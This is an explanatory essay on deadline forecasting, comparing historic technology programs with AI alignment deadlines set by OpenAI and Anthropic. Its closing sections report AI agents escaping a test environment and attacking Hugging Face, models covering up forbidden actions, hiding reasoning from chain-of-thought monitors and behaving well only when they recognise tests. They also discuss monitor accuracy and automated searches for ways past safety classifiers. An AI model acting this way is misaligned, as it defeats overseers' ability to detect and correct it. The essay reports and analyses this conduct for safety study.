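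The argument continued in 2019, when Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui claimed in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy rested on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg's group replied again. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question unsettled and note that some studies have found estimators too pessimistic.

### Is it sometimes better not to know?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that underestimating difficulties can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so an accurate forecast of the difficulties would scare them away from projects they could complete. He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo it depended on flowered and died, and the managers found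 other supplies.

Hirschman had studied eleven projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) tested his Hiding Hand idea on a much larger sample and found that the pattern he described was rare. Planners usually underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. Critics, including Lavagnon Ika, replied that such tests miss the wider effects on a country's development that interested Hirschman. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) answered that the Hiding Hand exists but isn't typical.

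The test is also stricter than it needs to be, because a project passes only if its benefits exceed their forecast by more than its costs exceed theirs. Suppose a project is forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 300, but it costs 150 and brings 270. It fails the test, even though it was well worth building because its benefits exceeded its costs by 120.

Cantarelli and colleagues summarize a study of 57 hydroelectric dams, partly financed by the World Bank, that gives Hirschman some support. Reference-class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that paid off, and would not have improved the results overall. This is a good reason not to reject every project with a large uplift. It doesn't justify hiding the difficulties, because a government that doesn't know about them will fund bad projects along with good ones.

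### When there is no obvious class

Any new project belongs to many classes. A narrow class may contain too few projects for reliable statistics, while a broad one mixes projects that have little in common. For a new technology, people can disagree about even which broad class to use.

Suppose engineers estimate that the first fusion power station will cost £10 billion. It would drive turbines with steam, like a coal plant, but it would also contain radioactive material and use equipment that nobody has built before. The averages below come from Flyvbjerg and Gardner, except the figure for pioneer chemical plants, which comes from RAND and covers estimates made during research.

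| Reference class | Average overrun | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel power stations | 16% | £11.6 billion |
| Aerospace projects | 60% | £16 billion |
| Pioneer chemical plants | About 100% | About £20 billion |
| Nuclear fission plants | 120% | £22 billion |

The highest forecast is nearly twice the lowest, and each class is defensible. The pioneer plants are probably the best match for the early design stage, but a promoter could reasonably argue for the power stations, much as Edinburgh's planners argued for roads.

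Brown and colleagues faced this problem in STEP, a British government program to build a prototype fusion plant. The program commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects from many industries, but the resulting uplift is confidential. As their own check, Brown and colleagues used a few public projects of similar scale, complexity and novelty, and calculated an uplift of 118 percent. That figure is unreliable, partly because the sample is small. They also say the cost of London's Crossrail railway rose 128 percent, from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion, but the increase was 28 percent.

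Reference classes usually leave out projects that nobody finished, because those have no final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded 46 projects from their 2002 sample because the available figures dated from before completion. Leaving out unfinished projects matters little for roads, which builders nearly always finish, but a great deal for research. Outside experts had checked early cost estimates for the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, a fusion machine at Princeton, but the US government cancelled it in 2008 after large overruns. A reference class of completed machines would not include it.

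The curriculum expert on Kahneman's textbook team knew what share of similar teams had never finished and how long the others had taken. The sponsor of a research program needs both kinds of figure, but the transport records show only how long finished projects took.

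## Programs that met their dates

Four American programs are famous for delivering a difficult technology on time. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, Apollo landed people on the Moon in 1969, Polaris put nuclear missiles on submarines in 1960, and Operation Warp Speed backed the Covid vaccines of 2020. All four needed technology that nobody had built before, so they are a fairer comparison for the nuclear aircraft or the Shuttle than railways are. But each also missed an earlier date, a cost estimate or a performance target.

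### The Manhattan Project

Nobody promised a single date for the atomic bomb, and the forecasts moved as the work went on.

| Forecast made | What was due |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | A bomb by early 1944 |
| December 1942 | A "good chance" of making one bomb a month by mid-1945 |
| June 1943 | A bomb around January 1945 |
| August 1944 | A uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 |

The uranium bomb was ready at the start of August 1945, about a year and a half later than first forecast, and an American bomber dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6. The last forecast, which the Department of Energy says General Leslie Groves gave the Army's chief of staff, was right almost to the day, but Groves made it only a year ahead.

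In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, wrote in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that it was impossible to predict when production would begin (Bush, 1942). He gave odds instead: an extremely small chance before June 1944, a somewhat better one before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. A sponsor can plan better with odds like these than with a single date, but the report's opening summary left them out and put the start of production around the turn of 1945.

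The Manhattan Project's early cost estimates were far too low. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*. A year later Bush put the whole program at around $400 million and warned that there were too many unknowns for even an approximate figure. By the end of 1945 the program had cost about $2 billion.

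Much of the Manhattan Project's money went on pursuing several methods of making bomb material at once. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor produces. In mid-1942 the planners had four methods and hoped to cut them to one or two within six months, but in December they decided that pursuing fewer than three was unsafe. A committee of industrial engineers thought that filtering uranium gas through porous barriers had the best overall chance of success, and that separating uranium with magnets was impractical at its current capacity. The magnetic plant ended up doing the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, using partly enriched uranium from other plants. If the government had built only the method the engineers favoured, it almost certainly would not have had a uranium bomb by August 1945.

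The plutonium bomb needed a new design in 1944. Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. But plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that would start the reaction too early and melt the pieces before they met. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944 and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Only a small group had been working on this, as a low priority. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, now reorganized it around implosion. The first test succeeded a year later, on 16 July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had hoped for implosion bombs by the end of June.

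The basic science was less certain than it looks in hindsight. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's history, records that when Los Alamos opened in 1943 there was still a remote possibility that an efficient nuclear explosion was impossible. The Manhattan Project also missed its original purpose, since it was driven by fear of a German bomb and Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the American bomb was ready.

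### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA did it on 20 July 1969, with five months to spare. The physics of the journey was well understood, and work on the huge F-1 engine had begun in the 1950s. But when Kennedy spoke, the United States had only 15 minutes of experience with people in space, and no two spacecraft had ever docked. The F-1 also tended to destroy itself when its flame became unstable. Engineers fixed this by setting off small bombs inside running engines and changing the fuel injector until the flame became stable again on its own.

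James Webb, the head of NASA, distrusted his staff's cost estimates for Apollo. According to The Strategist, an Australian site on defence policy, the estimators arrived at about $7 billion in 1961, and managers raised this to between $10 billion and $12 billion. Within hours Webb had raised it to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Johnson. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on a biography of Webb, gives the successive estimates as $10 billion, $13 billion and $20 billion, and says that Webb took the last figure to Congress. In both accounts he called the increase an "administrator's discount".

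Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* notes that in 1973 NASA reported a final cost of $25.4 billion. Before allowing for inflation, that is 27 percent more than Webb's figure but about 3.6 times the estimators' $7 billion. Measured against the lower figure, Apollo would be a notorious overrun. Webb had in effect raised the padded estimate by 67 to 100 percent, roughly the increase that early estimates needed for the pioneer chemical plants RAND studied.

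The deadline also had slack. In 1962 NASA was aiming to land in late 1967. That October, according to NASA, Webb told Kennedy what it would cost to land six or twelve months earlier, and both sums were considerable. Kennedy did not fund the earlier date. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA was able to stop crewed flights for 21 months, redesign the spacecraft and still meet the public deadline.

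NASA saved time by testing whole rockets. The usual practice was to fly a new first stage with dummy stages on top and add the real ones on later flights. In late 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, decided that the Saturn V would fly complete from the start. Its first flight, in November 1967, went well. On the second, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers worked out the causes from flight data and ground tests, and the third Saturn V carried three men around the Moon. This was a gamble, but NASA had reduced the risk by firing every stage on the ground first. The Shuttle went further in 1981 by carrying a crew on its first trip to orbit, so bold testing doesn't distinguish programs that met their goals from those that didn't.

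### Polaris

The Navy began the Polaris missile program in the mid-1950s and at first planned to have the missile ready in the early to mid-1960s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Navy moved the date up to 1960 and accepted a first missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500. It saved more time by cutting a half-built attack submarine in two and inserting a section for the missiles. The submarine went on its first patrol in November 1960, and missiles with the full range followed in 1962.

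The lower range requirement was a sensible trade, because a submarine can make up for a shorter range by sailing closer to its target. But the early planners also relied on a warhead that did not yet exist. In 1956 Edward Teller, who later oversold the X-ray laser, correctly predicted that a light enough warhead would be available within a few years.

Polaris became famous for a planning method called PERT. Planners drew a network of all the tasks and found the chain that would take longest. For each task they asked for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and combined them:

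expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

Under PERT, the scheduling method used on the Navy's Polaris missile program, a task that would probably take 6 weeks, but might take 4 or 14, counts as 7 weeks. *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960), an article in the Navy's own magazine, All Hands, gave the method much of the credit for the program's speed.

Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, concluded that PERT served at least as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), that computers, charts and publicists had won the program money and kept auditors away. "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed," as long as people believed in it for a time. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, returned to Sapolsky's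 study forty years later because he thought it had never received the credit it deserved. A guide to PERT from the Special Projects Office, which ran Polaris, also hints at an outside audience, since it explains that the defence secretary's office was closely watching how new weapons programs were managed.

PERT could not have removed optimism from the schedule, because its three duration estimates come from the people planning the work. Even their pessimistic estimates can be too low, as they were for many of the thesis students Buehler studied.

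### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed met its date for a vaccine but missed most of its early targets for doses. At the launch on 15 May 2020, the president said he hoped for a vaccine by the end of the year, and his health secretary, Alex Azar, gave the goal as January 2021 (Trump, 2020, *Remarks on Coronavirus Vaccine Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). Francis Collins, by then head of the National Institutes of Health, called the target "a stretch goal if there ever was one" (KFF Health News, *Trump Sets Hyper-Ambitious Goal Of Having Vaccine By End Of Year*). The Food and Drug Administration authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95 percent effective in trials.

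GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the government spread its bets. It backed six vaccines of three types: two used messenger RNA, two used a harmless carrier virus, and two used purified proteins. Variety matters because vaccines of one type can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that each type has a 50 percent chance of working against the virus, and that if it works, each vaccine of that type has an 80 percent chance of succeeding. With six vaccines of a single type, the chance of at least one success is

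0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁶) ≈ 50 percent

With two vaccines of each type, it is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²))³ ≈ 86 percent

Only the protein type had a track record in licensed vaccines, but the two messenger RNA vaccines were authorized first, and both protein vaccines were still unauthorized at the end of March 2021. A sponsor who backed only the proven technology would have missed the date.

Companies also overlapped their trials, and one finished in three weeks a data review that would normally have taken six months. The government paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department, says this added to the financial risk but not to the risk from the product. Reuters put the total cost at more than $30 billion, including money for vaccines that US regulators had not authorized.

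The coronavirus vaccines depended on earlier research as well as on money and a variety of approaches. Work on related viruses had shown which protein to aim at, which made the coronavirus an easier target than HIV. In 1984 another health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, after researchers had tried many approaches, no AIDS vaccine had reached the public.

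The program did much worse on its promises about doses. Moncef Slaoui, its chief scientist, said at the launch that he was confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. The contracts were for 55 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna together, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021). UPI (2020) reported how many people had received a shot by the end of the year, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives later production figures.

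| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| First vaccine by January 2021 | Two in December 2020 |
| 40 million doses from Pfizer by the end of 2020 | 16 million |
| 20 million people vaccinated by the end of 2020 | 2.8 million |
| 300 million doses in the first half of 2021 | 226 million by 29 March, with about 24 million more each week |

The last target comes from an August 2020 article by Slaoui and a colleague, excerpted in *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. The article set the date six months later than his original forecast. At the pace of late March, production would pass 300 million doses in late April, so the program met the later date comfortably.

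Slaoui told NPR that he had been repeating the program's goal, and that the program had to set aggressive timelines "knowing we may not meet them". Such timelines are a reasonable way to push manufacturers, but state officials needed a forecast because they were using the federal numbers to plan clinics, and those numbers kept changing.

Pfizer had refused development money, and its contract gave the government little power to check on production. Azar was still promising 20 million doses a month on television when Pfizer was already more than a month behind. His deputy chief of staff accused the company of concealing the truth, which Pfizer denies. But Pfizer, which had the least government supervision, was also the first company to win authorization, so Warp Speed deserves only some of the credit for meeting the date.

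### Five features compared

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Slack" means enough spare money, time or performance to absorb trouble and still give the sponsor what it mainly wanted.

| Program | Known science | Testable end state | Parallel approaches | Slack | Sponsor able to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly | Yes | Yes | Money | Yes |
| Apollo | Mostly | Yes | Few | Money and time | Yes |
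| Polaris | Partly | Yes | Some | Range | Yes |
| Warp Speed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Money | Partly |
| Space Shuttle | Mostly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | No | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Nuclear aircraft | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | No | Little | Partly |
| US fusion plan of 1976 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Developing alternatives in parallel seems to help when they would fail for different reasons. The nuclear aircraft program missed its goals despite paying for two kinds of engine. Both needed a reactor shield light enough to fly, so the second engine gave little protection against the main problem. The Manhattan Project's ways of making bomb material had much less in common. Apollo met its date with one rocket and one way of landing, both chosen early.

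A sponsor's power to change the plan could also do harm. The nuclear aircraft's sponsors kept changing the goal, whereas Los Alamos kept the same goal and changed its method after measurements showed that the old method would fail.

Programs start with different amounts of known science, and the Manhattan Project started with less than the Shuttle did. Programs that start with no workable method seem to do worst. The Human Genome Project fits this pattern, since it used a method that already worked and finished early. All four successes had a testable end state, but so did the nuclear aircraft and fusion, so a clear test shows when a program has failed but doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

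Slack separates the groups best, but it is also the easiest feature to read into a program's history once the outcome is known. The first Polaris could still do its job after its range was cut, while the reduced SDI could not have protected the whole country. But knowing that the missile worked also makes the cut look like good management, while SDI's smaller goals look like retreat. Similarly, a program that used up generous reserves and then failed might well appear in this table as one that had none.

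Urgency and political backing were common both in programs that met their dates and in those that failed. Reagan personally championed SDI, and fear of a Soviet rival drove the nuclear aircraft as well as Polaris. Webb spread Apollo's money around to build a powerful constituency, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and supporters of programs that failed did the same. Political backing may help indirectly by paying for slack. Congress accepted Webb's $20 billion, whereas the White House budget office would hardly have approved a Shuttle at double the price.

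Nine hand-picked programs can't show how much any of these features improves the odds. Suppose that none of the five has anything to do with success, and that each occurs in half of all large programs. The chance that a particular feature appears in all four successes is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28 percent

Someone who searched through 50 such features would find at least one 96 percent of the time. A few cases can still disprove a sweeping rule. The Manhattan Project shows that a program can succeed before its basic science is certain, and SDI shows that paying for many approaches doesn't guarantee that any of them will work.

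## AI alignment programs with fixed dates

Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have set dates for progress on alignment. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people, but it closed the team responsible after ten months. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal of detecting most of a model's problems from its internal workings by 2027. Anthropic added a list of smaller safety goals in 2026. By its own account it has met most of those that have come due, but in October it retired the only one devoted mainly to alignment.

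### Four years to align a superintelligence

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the most ambitious deadline, giving a new team four years, until July 2027. The company put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge. OpenAI thought that superintelligence, its term for AI much smarter than people, could arrive before 2030, and admitted that nobody at the company knew how to control it.

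Companies then aligned chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better. For example, a reviewer who can't follow long computer programs may choose a faulty one because it looks correct.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, calls for this first system to be "trustworthy", which was the difficult part. An automated researcher with hidden aims could propose alignment methods that don't work. OpenAI intended to

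1. train the system on tasks that people can't easily judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them;
2. check it by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal computation;
3. test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

Leike has argued that people could check an automated researcher's work because judging research is generally easier than producing it. That is clearly true of a mathematical proof, but less clearly true of the claim that a system smarter than any person will behave well, since testing the system might be dangerous. Deliberately misaligned models help, but they may be easier to catch than a model that becomes misaligned on its own.

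In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers that it has been solved. This is a demanding test, because OpenAI can't pass it by announcing a result. But the footnote doesn't specify which researchers have to agree, or how many, and experts who disagree about the danger may want very different evidence. July 2027 was a target rather than a forecast, since OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed.

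The team published one well-known result before it closed, in December 2023. The team had trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on answers from a much weaker model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, typically performing between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result encouraged people who hope to supervise systems smarter than themselves, although training on the weaker model's answers still failed to bring out much of what GPT-4 could do.

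### The promised computing power

OpenAI had promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other jobs. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 percent. Senior managers had also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

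One of these people said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled annually, the team's share of the total would be as follows.

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
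|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, the company could have given the team almost none for ten months without breaking the pledge. That would have made it nearly useless to the people planning the research, who had a deadline to meet.

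Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and the sources agreed on the main point, though not on when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, while another said it had existed from the start.

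OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike online. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and stressed rigorous testing of models in development. As Kahn reports it, their reply did not address the 20 percent.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI kept the idea of automating research after it closed the team. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set new target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. These are mainly capability goals, but OpenAI also wants the automated researcher to work on alignment.

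OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. The agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

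Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this last figure as three days of research output. It actually measures running time, and an agent can run all night without finding anything useful. OpenAI itself warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its individual measures. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project and that agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes

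0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55

of its former time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. The slow parts that remain, such as choosing what to study and waiting for chips, take up most of the schedule.

OpenAI's claim to have reached the intern goal is plausible because the definition is modest. The agents need direction, as an intern would, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. But the definition doesn't set a success rate or a limit on human help, and OpenAI both chose the measurements and judged the result. Such loose standards will be harder to apply to the 2028 goal, which Kahn describes as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

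OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help. A few weeks earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its security.

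OpenAI added further restrictions on 7 August, after early evidence that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59 percent less computing power in the training work OpenAI analyzed. Increased use of other models made up for about 85 percent of that reduction. The restrictions slowed work on the most dangerous model, as OpenAI intended, but hardly reduced total training.

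Pachocki (2026), Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, was gloomier. In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He described Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he was losing confidence in OpenAI's main method of checking alignment, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought).

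OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons why monitoring this reasoning is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

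Pachocki called for widespread voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. He also thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. Kahn called this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular, because a defender might get by with a model less capable but better aligned than the attackers', but it does depend on somebody being able to align that model.

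OpenAI's July 2027 deadline for solving superalignment is about seven months away. Meeting it would require convincing safety researchers generally that the problem is solved, and in September OpenAI's chief scientist was far from convinced. In 2023, OpenAI planned for an automated researcher to help solve alignment by the deadline, but it now expects to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028, eight months too late. Although the two systems are defined slightly differently and a less capable assistant could help sooner, OpenAI is very unlikely to meet the deadline.

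### Detecting most problems by 2027

Anthropic set a date for one part of alignment, finding out what is wrong with a model. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Amodei wanted a tool that would work like a medical scanner and could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that attackers could use.

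A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. Researchers had hoped to find out what each of its neurons, the small units that do the calculations, was for. But Amodei wrote that most neurons seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Anthropic and others therefore used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to look for features, which are combinations of neurons that represent a single concept. They found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so this was probably at most 3 percent of the total.

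Researchers also began to trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable diagnostic for even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That is at least three years after the 2027 goal. The two statements are compatible, because a tool could detect most problems in 2027 without yet being dependable for very advanced AI. But he seems to have chosen the earlier date mainly because of when the tool would be needed, since he thought AI systems equivalent to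 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The goal has no agreed test. To know whether a tool detects most problems, researchers need to know how many exist, and they can't count the ones they have missed. They can plant known flaws and count how many the tool finds, as Anthropic did, but natural flaws may be harder to spot. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

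### A change of method at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. The team had mostly tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this had proved difficult to achieve. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

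Lindsey also gave more urgent reasons. AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Like Pachocki, Lindsey worried that a model's written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

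Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first copy turns an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside the model, into a written description. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

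This training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so researchers have to check them by other means. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted a flaw in a model and had AI agents look for it, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

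Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in its everyday operations, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor needs to be very accurate when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. It would detect most problems, as Amodei's goal requires, but someone would have to sort through about 10,000 alarms to find them.

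Anthropic has changed its method more than its goal. Amodei promised detection in 2027, and the new priorities could bring that closer, since a tool can detect a lie without explaining every step that led to it. They are less promising for his longer-term hope of a scan that reveals a very wide range of problems, because a tool that explains only parts of a model may miss a kind of flaw that nobody thought to look for.

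### Google DeepMind's earlier change

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, though it had not set a date for its original aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) says the team was disappointed by progress, including its own, toward reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its work by how accurately the extracted features reproduced a model's activations. The scores improved, but it was hard to tell what a better score meant for safety.

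Nanda and colleagues learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a detector built from a few features would handle unfamiliar examples better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and decided to measure progress by proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble the ones researchers expect in future models. One such task is finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model. The team warned that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test even if it catches only models that openly write about lying.

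The main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did, so the result did not show that the problem was solved. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Their simple method, based on a single pair of contrasting prompts, worked better than sparse autoencoders.

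Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcaster Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He and his colleagues had been more cautious in writing, calling full reverse-engineering one bet among several and not ruling out its success.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up for the wrong reason. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits an early image model whose last layer had helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's design and weak research tools. In newer designs of the same size, trained on the same data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

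Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. Understanding single neurons is also a long way from predicting what a whole network will do. But if the hypothesis is right, two of the largest interpretability teams cut back their most ambitious research just as it was becoming easier.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing safety goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to get its departments to cooperate. It records changes to the goals and keeps the old wording in an archive called *Previous goals*. For several goals it also stated how confident it was of success, much as Vannevar Bush gave odds for the atomic bomb. Anthropic itself judged the results below.

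| Goal | Original date | Change | Result by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed when finished | Built |
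| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Publication rule reworded in July | Mostly met, then retired |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
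| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Not yet due |

Some of these goals, such as finishing a report or starting a project on time, required little more than effort, and Anthropic said it was fairly sure of meeting them. The automated search was a research problem, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of solving it.

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It pays outsiders to find ways past these classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that could do at least as well as all the outsiders together. It compared its automated system with the outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders'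 competitions had taken weeks or months.

This is a clear success by the test Anthropic set in February, and it came nearly three months ahead of schedule. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. The result also shows that Anthropic has become better at attacking its safeguards, which should help it strengthen them but doesn't mean they can now withstand attacks. The goal concerned people misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model pursuing its own aims.

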